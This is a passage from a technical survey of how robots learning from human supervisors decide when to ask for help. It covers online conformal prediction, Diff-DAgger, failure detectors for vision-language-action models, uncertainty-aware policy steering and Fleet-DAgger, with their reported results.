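In the whiteboard experiment, the interface requested an action from the supervisor with a 20 percent chance at each timestep. Zhao and colleagues did this to imitate a person who intervenes occasionally. The first label therefore arrives after five timesteps on average. If a supervisor intervened at only 1 percent of timesteps, it would arrive after an average of 100, the full length of a simulated run. The low request rates before the change exclude these random requests, which regularly demand the supervisor's attention.

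Real supervisors usually step in because the robot is doing something wrong, but the proof assumes that, for a given input, a label is equally likely to arrive whether the robot is right or wrong. If people correct only mistakes, almost every label is a miss, and the intervals become too wide. The method also requires p_t, the probability that a label arrives. This is easy to know when software generates the interventions and much harder when a person decides. If p_t is set to 20 percent but is really 5 percent, the robot's margins adjust at a quarter of the intended speed.

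Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) addressed the circularity in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*. At each step, their system either makes a prediction or asks for the right answer, and it gets no feedback on its predictions. It asks at random with probability 1/T^(1/3), where T is the planned number of steps. For 1,000 steps it asks 10 percent of the time, and for a million steps 1 percent. They proved that, in the worst case, no other way of choosing when to ask does better with the same number of questions.

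Their guarantee is also loose until the system has run for many steps. If the system chooses between six thresholds, the expected share of correct sets may fall up to 37 percentage points short of the chosen level after 1,000 steps, and up to 3.7 points short after a million. In tests on a program that screens chatbot prompts, asking about 5 percent of the time gave sets only moderately larger than those of a method that saw every answer. They did not test robots, but the proof suggests that a robot must make some random checks if it has no other way to discover that its supervisor has changed.

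### Unreliable labels and other moving thresholds

The update also treats every label as correct. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026) showed that the usual guarantee fails when some reports of hits and misses are wrong. Random mistakes make the sets too large because hits are more common than misses, so more hits are misreported as misses than the reverse. With a target miss rate of 10 percent and 5 percent of reports wrong, the true miss rate would settle at about 5.6 percent, and the robot would ask for help too often. One of their remedies ignores any report that cannot be true, such as a miss when the interval covers every possible action.

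Other recent systems adjust their thresholds for different reasons. *ASkDAgger* (2025) adjusts its threshold for asking during training to meet a goal set by the user, such as a minimum success rate with help. *AutoIntervene* (2026) recalculates its thresholds between rounds of training, using held-out successful demonstrations. If the supervisor changed style during a round, those demonstrations would still reflect the previous style.

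ConformalDAgger can ask only for actions, so it learns a new preference through a series of corrections, even though a person could explain the change to a zigzag in one sentence. The robot in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* can ask questions in words as well as request a physical intervention.

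## Diff-DAgger and later tests of uncertainty in large robot policies

EnsembleDAgger, which hands control to a human when its networks disagree, can ask for help needlessly when a task has several good solutions. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) replaced disagreement with a test that needs only one policy. Researchers have since looked for similar signals inside vision-language-action models, which are usually too expensive to train several times.

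### Two good ways round an obstacle

Suppose the demonstrations pass an obstacle on both sides, and five networks propose steering commands of −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, where negative means left. Each command avoids the obstacle, but the robot asks for help because their variance is 0.61, about twelve times the limit of 0.05 in the earlier EnsembleDAgger example. Their mean is −0.16, which would take the robot almost straight into the obstacle.

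Lee and colleagues showed the effect with a simulated point that could reach its goal by going around a circle in either direction. Disagreement between policies separated the two familiar paths from unexplored areas, but it failed at the fork because the policies' plans differed even though every plan was good. The problem can get worse when policies plan several actions ahead, because two good plans that start close together may end far apart.

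The harm this causes depends on the threshold. With a low fixed threshold, the robot asks for help at every fork. If the threshold is a high quantile of the disagreement on the training data, forks in that data raise the threshold, and the robot may then fail to ask for help when it is in trouble elsewhere.

### The diffusion loss as a trigger

Diff-DAgger uses a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a short sequence of actions. Different noise samples can produce the left-hand plan or the right-hand plan, so one network can represent both.

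During training, the algorithm takes a demonstrated sequence of actions, mixes it with random noise, and has the network work out the noise from the mixture and the current observation. In the simplest version, the loss is

L = ‖ε − f(o, √α_t · a + √(1 − α_t) · ε, t)‖²

where a is the action sequence, ε the noise, o the observation and f the network. The step t determines α_t, which sets how much of the original sequence remains. Lee and colleagues had their network predict a combination of noise and action instead, because training converged faster.

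While working, the robot treats its proposed plan like a training example. It adds noise to the plan, measures how well the network removes it, and averages the loss over 512 random draws of the noise and the diffusion step. The network was trained on both left-hand and right-hand plans, so the loss should be low for either, but it should be high in a situation unlike any in the demonstrations.

The algorithm sets the threshold by computing the same loss for every training example and taking a high quantile, the 99th percentile in most tasks. The robot usually asks for help only if its loss exceeds the threshold at two checks in a row, which reduces false alarms. If a single check were enough, and each check had an independent 1 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, an ordinary run with 50 checks would trigger a request about 40 percent of the time.

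After the robot asks for help, the supervisor finishes the task. The algorithm retrains the policy and recomputes the threshold after every few interventions. ThriftyDAgger keeps requests within a set budget, whereas Diff-DAgger sets its threshold at a quantile computed from the demonstrations, so a robot that learns to stay close to them can stop asking for help.

### Failures caught and false alarms

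Lee and colleagues tested Diff-DAgger on three simulated tasks: stacking one cube on another, pushing a T-shaped block into position, and plugging a charger into a socket. Programs acted as supervisors. For the pushing task, they trained one program to prefer turning the block clockwise and another to prefer counterclockwise, to compare learning from one supervisor with learning from two.

Each policy was trained until it succeeded in roughly half its runs. It then attempted the task 100 times without help, and the researchers recorded whether the trigger fired in each run. The first number in the table is the share of failed runs in which the trigger fired, and the second is the share of successful runs in which it did.

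| Task | Diff-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 88% / 23% | 81% / 69% | 95% / 79% |
| Pushing, one teacher | 83% / 8% | 100% / 89% | 100% / 98% |
| Pushing, two teachers | 100% / 48% | 29% / 10% | 58% / 34% |
| Plugging | 68% / 18% | 22% / 73% | 26% / 69% |

With one teacher, the two older schemes caught every failed push because they asked for help in almost every run. They missed many failures when there were two teachers, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the conflicting demonstrations raised the level of disagreement that the schemes treated as normal. In the plugging task, both schemes asked for help more often in successful runs than in failed ones, which is worse than chance.

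Diff-DAgger also gave many more false alarms with two teachers, 48 percent compared with 8. Part of the increase may be due to the threshold, which the researchers lowered from the 99th to the 90th percentile for that task. All three schemes used the same percentile in each task, and a different one might suit an ensemble better. The per-task rates are still a better guide than the paper's reported 39 percent improvement in failure prediction, which does not follow from them.

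One example from the plugging task shows why the timing of a request matters. With Diff-DAgger, the robot asked for help at 9.1 seconds, when the charger began to slip in its gripper, and the supervisor completed the task. With ThriftyDAgger, the robot kept trying to insert the slipping charger, dropped it, and asked at 14.7 seconds. With EnsembleDAgger, the robot made no progress and never asked, and the time limit automatically brought in the supervisor at 25.0 seconds.

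The table's scoring would count ThriftyDAgger's request as a caught failure even though the charger had already fallen. The example also makes Diff-DAgger look somewhat better than it is, since its trigger never fired in 32 percent of failed plugging runs.

### What the robots learned from the help

Diff-DAgger's requests also led to better policies. The next table shows how often policies that used camera images succeeded without human help. For each task, every method had the same number of demonstrations. Each simulated rate comes from 100 runs and each real-robot rate from 20.

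| Task | Behaviour cloning | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 85% | 83% | 86% | 94% |
| Pushing, one teacher | 72% | 81% | 81% | 87% |
| Pushing, two teachers | 71% | 59% | 68% | 79% |
| Plugging | 49% | 37% | 47% | 84% |
| Stacking, real arm | 60% | – | – | 80% |
| Loading bread into a toaster, real arm | 80% | – | – | 95% |

When the policies received exact object positions instead of images, Diff-DAgger again had the highest success rate on every simulated task. EnsembleDAgger did worse than behaviour cloning, which never asks for help, in seven of the eight simulated settings. Lee and colleagues think that EnsembleDAgger missed failures and the robot ended up far from the states that mattered, so the supervisor's corrections taught it little. On the real arm, Diff-DAgger's gains were four more successes in 20 stacking runs and three more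 in 20 loading runs, which could be due to chance.

A single policy also takes less time to train than the five in the ensemble. On the image-based pushing task, one round of training and threshold setting took 0.54 hours with Diff-DAgger, 7.8 times faster than with EnsembleDAgger. Training alone was 5.1 times faster, and choosing actions was 3.8 times faster.

Diff-DAgger's false-alarm rates have not been low in every test. In the 2026 tests by Li and colleagues described earlier, it frequently interrupted a real robot arm that was doing well.

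### Distance from the demonstrations

A vision-language-action model turns each observation into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise the images, the instruction and the arm's position. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) estimate uncertainty by measuring how far a new embedding lies from those of the training demonstrations, without retraining or altering the policy.

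Their score is the variance of a Gaussian process. With only one stored observation it would be

u = 1 − k² / (1 + λ), with k = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between the new embedding and the stored one, ℓ sets what counts as close, and λ is a small constant. If λ is 0.001, the score is 0.001 at the stored observation, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ, and almost 1 at three times that distance. The full formula combines all the stored observations and allows for overlap between them.

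They tested two versions on SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, using LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. One version uses embeddings from the part of the model that processes images and language, and the other uses embeddings from the part that produces actions. The first took 0.8 minutes of computing to score 500 starting situations, the second took 8.9 minutes, and an ensemble of two policies took 38.8 minutes.

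Both versions ranked the ten tasks by difficulty about as well as the ensemble did, but counting the demonstrations for each task worked at least as well. Seven of the ten tasks had no demonstrations at first, so the scores mostly identified tasks the robot had never practised.

Predicting which attempts at the same task would fail was much harder. Researchers often measure this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 50 percent. After ten rounds of extra demonstrations, the action-based version reached 61 percent within a task, the image-and-language version 57 and the ensemble 55. Much of the outcome also couldn't be predicted from the starting situation, because differences between repeated runs from the same situation accounted for 44 percent of the variation in success.

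The scores worked better when Keller and colleagues made some situations clearly unusual, for example by blacking out the wrist camera or rewording the instruction. The AUC for failures within a task then rose to 79 percent for the action-based version and 75 percent for the ensemble.

How unusual a change appeared was still an inconsistent guide to how much it harmed performance. Some changes that the action-based version detected almost perfectly reduced the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others led to complete failure. Mild image noise raised a separate score for the wrist camera but caused no observed drop in success. When the robot received a hand position that was wrong by 3 centimetres, the image-and-language version did not detect the error, and the action-based version did only slightly better than chance.

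These tests mostly concern whether to hand over a task before it starts. Keller and colleagues also changed the scene during runs and found that the scores changed in response, but they acknowledge that this does not show whether a warning would come before a failure or how often a robot would raise a false alarm.

### Learning from failed runs

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network on the internal features of a vision-language-action model to output a failure score at each moment. Unlike a distance score, this score uses information about whether the robot succeeds, because the training data include both successful and failed runs. A conformal threshold, calibrated on successful runs, is meant to limit false alarms to a chosen rate.

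Gu and colleagues tested two versions of the detector on three large policies and left some tasks out of its training. In simulation, the version that did better on new tasks had an average AUC of 78 percent on them and 81 percent on familiar tasks. Scores based on the probability a policy assigned to its own actions averaged between 54 and 62 percent on new tasks, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

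On a real robot arm, the detector's AUC fell from 87 percent on familiar tasks to 64 percent on new ones. The team had recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and held back three tasks at a time. They suggest that the failures were too varied to produce a common pattern in the policy's features.

False alarms also exceeded the chosen limit on new tasks in three of the five test settings, because the calibration runs came from other tasks. In one simulated setting, with the false-alarm limit set at 15 percent, the detector predicted 40 percent of the failures after the first timestep. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the detector must have responded to the scene or the instruction rather than to a visible mistake.

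In LIBERO, successful runs end early and failed runs continue until the time limit, so a failure detector that only measured elapsed time would look perfect. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing scores at the same moment in every run of a task.

### Warning before the mistake

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted a failure as caught only if the alarm came no later than the failure. An AI model labelled the time of each failure from video. When the researchers shifted these times later by up to two seconds, the detectors ranked in the same order on their main simulated benchmark.

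The VLA-TuG detector also uses a large policy's internal features, but it learns only from the part of a failed run before the failure. The SAFE detector treats every step of a failed run as an example of failure, including steps after an object has fallen, so it may learn to recognise the aftermath. When VLA-TuG learned from every step too, its early detection on new kinds of skill fell from 39 to 22 percent, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent.

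VLA-TuG's calibration looks for a threshold that keeps false alarms below a set limit and catches at least a set share of failures in time. If the calibration data cannot support both requirements, it gives no threshold. The researchers repeated the experiment 14 times on simulated tasks, and the rates below come from the repetitions that produced a threshold.

| Limit on false alarms | Repetitions with a threshold | Familiar tasks: caught in time / false alarms | New tasks: caught in time / false alarms |
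|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7 | 39.2% / 5.3% | 27.1% / 9.8% |
| 20% | 7 | 58.1% / 10.4% | 37.0% / 15.5% |
| 30% | 7 | 68.2% / 15.2% | 50.6% / 24.5% |
| 50% | 10 | 84.5% / 31.1% | 77.6% / 59.2% |

At a 10 percent limit, the method never found a threshold. On new tasks, it had to interrupt about a quarter of successful runs to catch half the failures in time.

These false-alarm rates would burden the supervisor more if the robot rarely failed. The policy failed in 58 percent of all runs on this benchmark. If only 50 of 1,000 runs failed and the new-task rates at the 20 percent limit still applied, the detector would warn of about 18 failures in time and interrupt 147 successful runs, or about eight false alarms for every useful one.

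Detecting failures was harder on a real arm. On new tasks, VLA-TuG caught an average of 26 percent of failures in time across false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent, and the SAFE detector caught 25 percent. Flagging runs at random would catch 20 percent. These averages are rough because each calibration set had at most 14 successful runs.

### Confident mistakes

The diffusion loss and the distance score detect departures from the demonstrations. Either could respond to a slipping charger, because the slip changes what the robot observes. But both could miss a robot reaching smoothly for the wrong cup in a familiar kitchen, because the scene matches the demonstrations and the plan may look like one the policy has learned. The diffusion loss is especially prone to this error because it uses the policy to check a plan that the same policy just proposed.

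Such mistakes can be common. In the simulated benchmark that Podolinsky and colleagues used for the table above, the robot acted on the wrong object or control in 37 percent of failures and took the right object to the wrong place in another 12 percent. On their real arm, 57 percent of failures were bad grasps and only 1 percent involved the wrong object. A detector's overall score on either set does not measure how well it detects each kind of failure.

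Detectors trained on failures have a better chance of catching confident mistakes, because the policy's features may differ between correct and incorrect choices even when the movement looks normal. In one simulated run, a robot had to put a bowl in the left compartment of a drainer but headed for the right compartment. VLA-TuG raised an alarm before the robot released the bowl. After a correction towards the left, the policy resumed and completed the task.

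## Uncertainty-aware policy steering, which chooses between acting, asking and learning

The detectors in the previous section can signal that a robot needs help, but not what kind. If the robot does not know which hole a block belongs in, the supervisor can answer in one word. If it knows the hole but cannot get the block in, the supervisor has to take the controls and demonstrate. Demonstrating takes far more effort than answering, so a robot that can tell these situations apart could save much of its supervisor's time.

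In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Jessie Yuan, Yilin Wu and Andrea Bajcsy describe a robot that chooses between the two kinds of help. They build on policy steering, in which a trained policy proposes several plans and a separate model picks one. Wu, Tian and colleagues introduced an earlier version, Forewarn, in *From Foresight to Forethought*. Like the newer system, Forewarn uses a vision-language model to pick the plan, but it relies on the model's top answer regardless of its confidence. The newer system, uncertainty-aware policy steering, calibrates that answer first.

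### From ten plans to a list of outcomes

At each stage of a task, such as grasping or placing, the robot goes through these steps:

1. A diffusion policy proposes ten action sequences.
2. A world model predicts the camera images that each sequence would produce.
3. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence.
4. A program merges descriptions that mean the same thing and adds the option "none of the above".
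5. A vision-language model gives each option a probability of matching the person's instruction.
6. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off, which conformal prediction sets for whole tasks, as in KnowNo.

The second step is hard because the policy plans only a short movement at a time, after which a sequence heading for the left hole may look the same as one heading for the right. The system therefore gives the last predicted image back to the policy, which plans the next short movement from it, and repeats this until the predictions cover the whole stage. An error in an early image can affect all later plans and predictions.

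The options describe what the world model predicts the policy would achieve. KnowNo's options were steps written by a language model, which could include a movement the robot had never learned. Here, if none of the ten predicted outcomes matches the instruction, "none of the above" is a sign that the policy cannot do the task. Sampling ten plans also avoids some needless requests for help, since a robot that checked only one plan might ask when another would have worked.

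### One block and three requests

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the choice with a robot whose plans either drop the block into one of the two back holes or fail to insert it. The table gives the plans' probabilities for three instructions.

| Option | "Put the block in the hole in the back left corner" | "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" | "Put the block in the front left hole" |
|---|---|---|---|
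| Robot fails to insert the block | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Block goes into the back left hole | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Block goes into the back right hole | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| None of the above | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.87 |

Suppose the cut-off is 0.30. For the first instruction, only the back left hole remains, so the robot acts. For the second, both holes remain, so the robot asks whether the person wants left or right. The model rewrites the instruction to include the answer and scores the options again. For the third, only "none of the above" remains. The robot then picks one of its sequences at random and asks the person to correct it.

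A vision-language model is often too confident to produce such balanced probabilities directly. If all ten sequences put the block in the right hole, a model that hears "my dominant-hand side" tends to choose the right hole and overlook left-handed people. Yuan and colleagues therefore query it in three stages. It lists what the person might mean, estimates the probability of each meaning, and then scores the options separately for each meaning. The final probability of an option y is

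P(y) = Σ P(y | θ) × P(θ)

where θ runs over the possible meanings. Suppose the model gives "right" a probability of 0.6 and "left" 0.4, and gives the best option for each meaning 0.95. The right hole then gets 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, and "none of the above" gets 0.41. Both reach the cut-off, so the robot asks. If the person answers "left", only "none of the above" should remain, and the robot requests a demonstration.

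"None of the above" can also be the right answer when a demonstration would not help. The tabletop may have no front left hole, or the request may be dangerous. A robot with only the three responses of Yuan and colleagues might then ask a person to demonstrate an unsafe task. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) distinguishes clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe instructions, and lets the robot refuse the last two. In written test scenarios, the system carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions.

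### Keeping every acceptable option

KnowNo calibrates on the acceptable option with the highest probability, so its prediction set may leave out the others. Yuan and colleagues wanted the set to contain every acceptable option, so they calibrate on the one with the lowest probability. For a task with several stages, the nonconformity score is

κ = 1 − min over stages (min over acceptable options P(y))

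For "my dominant-hand side", both back holes are acceptable until the person says which hand they use. The score is 1 − 0.39 = 0.61, compared with 0.58 under KnowNo's rule. If the model had given the two holes probabilities of 0.80 and 0.12, the scores would be 0.88 and 0.20 respectively. Higher scores lower the cut-off, so more options remain and the robot asks more often.

The number of acceptable options also limits how high the cut-off can be. Two options cannot both have a probability above 0.5, so every ambiguous task with two acceptable outcomes scores at least 0.5. Half of the calibration tasks were ambiguous and the target was 85 percent, so the cut-off could not exceed 0.5. With four acceptable bins instead of two, it could not exceed 0.25. The same cut-off applies to clear instructions, so the robot would also ask about those whenever the model gave a wrong bin a probability of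 0.25.

Some of these questions are needless. For example, Yuan and colleagues labelled an instruction to move a cup into "any bin" as ambiguous. Either bin would satisfy the person, but the calibration counts a set with only one bin as an error.

### Learning a correction

After a demonstration, the system leaves the original policy unchanged and trains a small addition to it, a method called residual learning. While the person steers, the policy keeps computing what it would have done, and the program records the difference:

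Δa = a_human − a_policy

If the policy would have moved the gripper 2 centimetres to the left and the person moved it 5, the correction is 3 centimetres to the left. One network learns to predict these corrections from the camera images, the arm's position and the policy's action. A second network learns to recognise when the person was in control, and the robot adds a correction only at such moments.

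On the next task, the robot allows corrections in five of its ten sequences and leaves the other five unchanged. If the correction pushes the block towards the left-hand hole too often, the unchanged sequences may still reach the right-hand one, and the vision-language model can choose between them. The correction also changes which outcomes are among the options, so Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after training. Recalibration requires labelled tasks, and they do not count the labelling as part of the supervisor's effort.

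### Tests with a nut, a cup and a block

The researchers tested the system on one simulated task and two real ones. In simulation, an arm placed a square nut on a peg with its handle facing left or right. A real arm put a cup into a bin marked "clean" or one marked "dirty", and inserted a table leg into one of two holes. They trained the policies on 120 demonstrations for the simulated task and 100 for each real one, divided between the two possible outcomes. The world models also learned from several hundred runs of the policies, including failures.

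For each task, they calibrated on 80 instructions, half of them ambiguous, and tested on 40. They aimed for a set of options that included every acceptable one in 85 percent of cases. Ideally, the set would contain two options for an ambiguous instruction and one otherwise.

With the three-stage query, conformal prediction reached the target on all three tasks and best balanced coverage against needless questions. When the model instead reasoned step by step before scoring, it classed almost everything as ambiguous, and the robot often asked for help in nearly every case. KnowNo's comparison method, Simple Set, kept too many options for clear instructions. Another method, which adds options until their total probability reaches a calibrated level, often left out an acceptable option when the instruction was ambiguous.

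The model's stated probabilities worked better than the ones KnowNo uses, which are the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters. The letter probabilities were so concentrated on certain options that other acceptable ones dropped out of the set.

The tests were small and fairly easy. The simulated and cup tests each included 20 clear instructions, and only about a quarter of these were beyond the policy's abilities, so the results for "none of the above" depend on five or six cases per task. The cup test also used a random selection of the calibration instructions, with new plans from the policy, so those results do not show how the robot would cope with unfamiliar wording.

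The next table shows how often the robot did what the person wanted. Each cell gives the success rate for clear instructions and then for ambiguous ones, from 20 trials each.

| Method | Nut | Cup | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 45% / 25% | 35% / 35% | 30% / 30% |
| EnsembleDAgger with learned correction | 45% / 30% | 40% / 50% | 30% / 35% |
| HG-DAgger with learned correction | 60% / 45% | 50% / 55% | 30% / 40% |
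| Forewarn (uncalibrated steering) | 65% / 25% | 80% / 50% | 65% / 40% |
| Calibrated steering with questions | 60% / 55% | 85% / 65% | 70% / 55% |
| Calibrated steering with questions and learned correction | 70% / 65% | 90% / 80% | 75% / 70% |

Yuan and colleagues report a 30 percent improvement over uncalibrated steering in ambiguous scenarios. On the two real tasks, success rose by 30 percentage points, from 50 to 80 percent on one and from 40 to 70 percent on the other. Calibration and questions alone added 15 points, or three more successes in 20 trials, and the learned correction added the other 15. In simulation, calibration and questions added 30 points without any correction.

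Calibration had a clearer effect on wrong actions. With ambiguous instructions about the cup, Forewarn chose a failing action in 8 of 20 trials. The calibrated system did so in 2, and correctly requested a demonstration in 5 others. After learning from demonstrations, it no longer made such requests, but it chose a failing action in 4 trials. Over all 40 cup trials, this learning raised successes from 30 to 34 and failing actions from 3 to 6. In simulation, it reduced failing actions from 6 to 4. The counts are too small to show whether learning makes failing actions more common.

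### Fewer steps of human control

The supervisor controlled the robot for a smaller share of each run than with either human-gated or robot-gated learning.

| Method | Nut | Cup | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger, human-gated | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| EnsembleDAgger, robot-gated | 27% | 16% | 26% |
| Calibrated steering | 5.8% | 6% | 5% |

These shares count a question as one step of human control. A step on a robot arm usually lasts a fraction of a second, and nobody can read and answer a question that quickly. Counting a more realistic number of steps per question could erase the one-point advantage over HG-DAgger on the block task. Like the burden measure of Hoque and colleagues, the shares also leave out the time HG-DAgger's supervisor spends watching.

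Yuan and colleagues gave each method the same number of interventions to compare what the robots learned. The steering system ended with much higher success rates, but it could also choose among ten plans and ask questions. The DAgger robots could do neither, so they had to guess which bin the person meant when an instruction was ambiguous.

The gain from the correction alone is a fairer measure of how useful the demonstrations were. For the cup, HG-DAgger's correction added 15 points for clear instructions and 20 for ambiguous ones, while the steering system's added 5 and 15. HG-DAgger also gained more on the nut task but less on the block task. Its policy started from a lower success rate, so it had more room to improve. Even so, these results give little reason to think that demonstrations requested through "none of the above" teach a robot more than those a watching person chooses to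 give. However, Yuan and colleagues found that after training, the DAgger robots tended to lose one of the two ways of doing the task, while their own kept both.

### When a question or a demonstration is worth its cost

Yuan and colleagues derive their cut-off from an acceptable error rate, so it stays the same whether the person is standing idle or busy with something urgent. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) instead compares costs. After a failure, a robot can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person first, and the person's answer is right 80 percent of the time, uninformative 15 percent and wrong 5 percent. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs in the paper's example are

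- acting: 11 − 10p
- asking: 6 − 1.5p

At p = 0.4, the total penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so the robot should ask. At p = 0.8, it is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking, so the robot should act. The totals for asking include a penalty of 3 for the question itself, which makes the two options equal at about p = 0.59. If the question's penalty is 1, the robot should ask whenever p is below 0.82. If it is 10, the robot should never ask.

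Instead of requesting a demonstration, a robot can also leave the task to the person. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that makes this choice for a whole list of tasks. In simulation, the penalty was 20 for asking about a preference, 80 for having the person do the task, and 50 for a demonstration from an experienced teacher or 200 for one from a novice. With 15 objects to move, the planner requested an average of 4.4 demonstrations from the experienced teacher and left 2.4 objects for them to move. With the novice, it requested an average of 0.4 demonstrations and left 13.2 objects.

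The planner asks about a preference only if the robot is going to do the task itself. On a real conveyor with 20 objects per run, it asked an average of 1.5 such questions, while a planner that asked whenever its confidence was low asked 14. Its total cost was 870, compared with 1,075 for the other planner. In a separate run, the arm could not learn to pick up a white mug, possibly because the shiny surface interfered with its camera. The cost-based planner left all the mugs to the person, while the other planner kept requesting demonstrations.

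Uncertainty-aware policy steering has no such rule for giving up. It keeps requesting demonstrations as long as "none of the above" is the only option left, even for a cup that its gripper cannot hold. But the planner of Vats and colleagues needs the list of tasks in advance, which is rarely possible in a home.

### When the world model is wrong

Every choice in the system depends on predicted outcomes, and Yuan and colleagues assume that the predictions and their descriptions are correct. Suppose the world model predicts that a block will drop into the hole when it will actually catch on the rim. The vision-language model then receives a description of a successful insertion and gives it a high probability. Only one option remains, so the robot acts without asking for an answer or a demonstration, since the failure was never among the options.

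Calibration does not correct this error. People label the calibration data by marking which descriptions match the instruction, so a false description of success counts as a correct option. The guarantee covers the choice among descriptions, but covers the policy's ability only as far as the world model predicts it accurately.

Labelling options by what happened on the real robot would at least count the jammed block as an error. The correct option would then be "none of the above", to which the model may have given a probability of only 0.05. Calibration could include that option only by lowering the cut-off, which would make the robot ask "left or right?" more often, even though neither answer would free the block. The robot requests a demonstration only when every other option falls below the cut-off, and that requires a better prediction.

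The tests show signs of this problem. When the robot could ask questions but had no learned correction, it succeeded or correctly requested a demonstration in 36 of 40 cup trials (90 percent) but only 32 of 40 nut trials (80 percent), below the 85 percent target. Yuan and colleagues attribute the weaker final results on the nut and block tasks to the difficulty of predicting precise contact.

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, showed that optimistic predictions can make steering ineffective. Their robot arm slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. Tape on the spatula changed its friction, so the same movement could serve the egg or flip it over. A vision-language-action model proposed eight action sequences, and the robot used a world model to choose the one with the best predicted outcome. Over 20 trials, steering worked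 no better than the policy alone, because the world model predicted good outcomes for risky movements.

They then had the robot judge each sequence by a bad but plausible outcome. A second network learns to shift the world model's predictions towards failure. Conformal prediction on held-out runs limits the size of this shift, and another check excludes predictions unlike anything in the training data. Success rose from 35 to 70 percent. Without the second check, the system predicted failure even for safe movements and could hardly tell them from risky ones. *StressDream* (2026) reports a similar result for world models that generate video, where an unrestricted search for failures produced implausibly low safety scores.

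Pessimistic predictions could make "none of the above" a better warning, since a plan that might flip the egg would no longer be predicted to succeed. Seo and Bajcsy did not test this, and their robot never asks for help. They acknowledge that their limits only approximate what is physically plausible, so the system can still miss a critical outcome or become too cautious. An overly cautious robot that asks for help would have people demonstrate movements it can already perform.

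Better predictions would not solve every problem either. *DREAMSTEER* (2026), which also steers a policy with a world model, describes wrong choices made when different outcomes looked alike from the single camera. Prediction also slows the robot down. Proposing actions took 0.08 seconds there, predicting their outcomes 0.59 and scoring them 0.37. A robot can wait a second before picking up a cup, but a second may be too long when a charger is already slipping from its gripper.

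## Fleet-DAgger and Sirius-Fleet, where a few people supervise many robots

In most of the experiments so far, a robot that asked for help got it immediately. When a few people supervise many robots, several may ask at once, and the fleet needs a rule for which robot gets help first. Robots left waiting may fail, or block a road if they are driverless taxis. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared such rules for fleets that learn while they work. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sirius-Fleet, which focuses on the request itself and uses a world model to ask for help before a failure happens.

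### The fleet and its people

Fleet-DAgger assumes N robots and M people, with N much larger than M. All the robots run the same policy on separate tasks of the same kind, and a correction to one robot becomes training data for all of them. Each person can help only one robot at a time, and each robot can have only one helper.

People can steer a robot that is still working, which produces training data. If a robot has fallen over or is stuck, someone has to perform a hard reset, which takes a fixed number of timesteps and produces none. The robot stands idle until the reset is finished.

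Resetting failed robots can take up all of a small staff's time. If each reset takes five timesteps, one person supervising 100 robots falls behind once each working robot fails more than about once every 500 timesteps. When Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots with one person, the robots failed faster than that person could reset them.

### Ranking the requests

In the ThriftyDAgger user study, people helped three robots in the order in which they had asked. Fleet-DAgger instead gives every robot a priority score at each timestep, based on its current state and the current policy. It then assigns people as follows:

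1. A person stays with their robot until a reset is complete or until they have steered for a minimum time.
2. Everyone else goes to the robots with the highest scores, which may mean staying with the same robot.
3. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

This scheme works with different scoring rules. The researchers' own rule, C.U.R. (constraint, uncertainty, risk), puts robots that need a hard reset first. It then takes robots whose ensemble variance is above a threshold, in order from most to least uncertain. Robots whose estimated risk of a hard failure is above a second threshold come last. A network like ThriftyDAgger's estimates this risk, but it learns from recorded hard failures instead of successes.

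Suppose two people supervise five walking robots. The uncertainty threshold is 0.05, the risk threshold is 0.5, and each reset or period of steering lasts at least five timesteps. Hoque and colleagues used these settings for their simulated walkers, but the robots' scores here are invented.

| Robot | Condition | Uncertainty | Risk of falling | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fallen | – | – | 1 |
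| B | Walking | 0.12 | 0.30 | 2 |
| C | Walking | 0.07 | 0.90 | 3 |
| D | Walking | 0.02 | 0.70 | 4 |
| E | Walking | 0.01 | 0.10 | No request |

The first person resets A and the second steers B. Robot C waits because C.U.R. ranks uncertainty above risk, even though C is three times as likely to fall as B. Five timesteps later, A is walking safely, C has fallen, and B's uncertainty is still 0.08. The first person moves to C, the second stays with B, and D is still waiting. Ranking risk first would have sent the second person to C in time to prevent the fall, but the policy would have learned less about B's unfamiliar situation.

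C.U.R. treats hard failures differently for the first 250 to 2,500 timesteps, depending on the task. It leaves fallen robots where they are and has people steer the others. An untrained robot would probably soon fall again, so Hoque and colleagues considered steering a better use of people's time.

### Return on human effort

To compare these rules, Hoque and colleagues defined return on human effort as the expected value of

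(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

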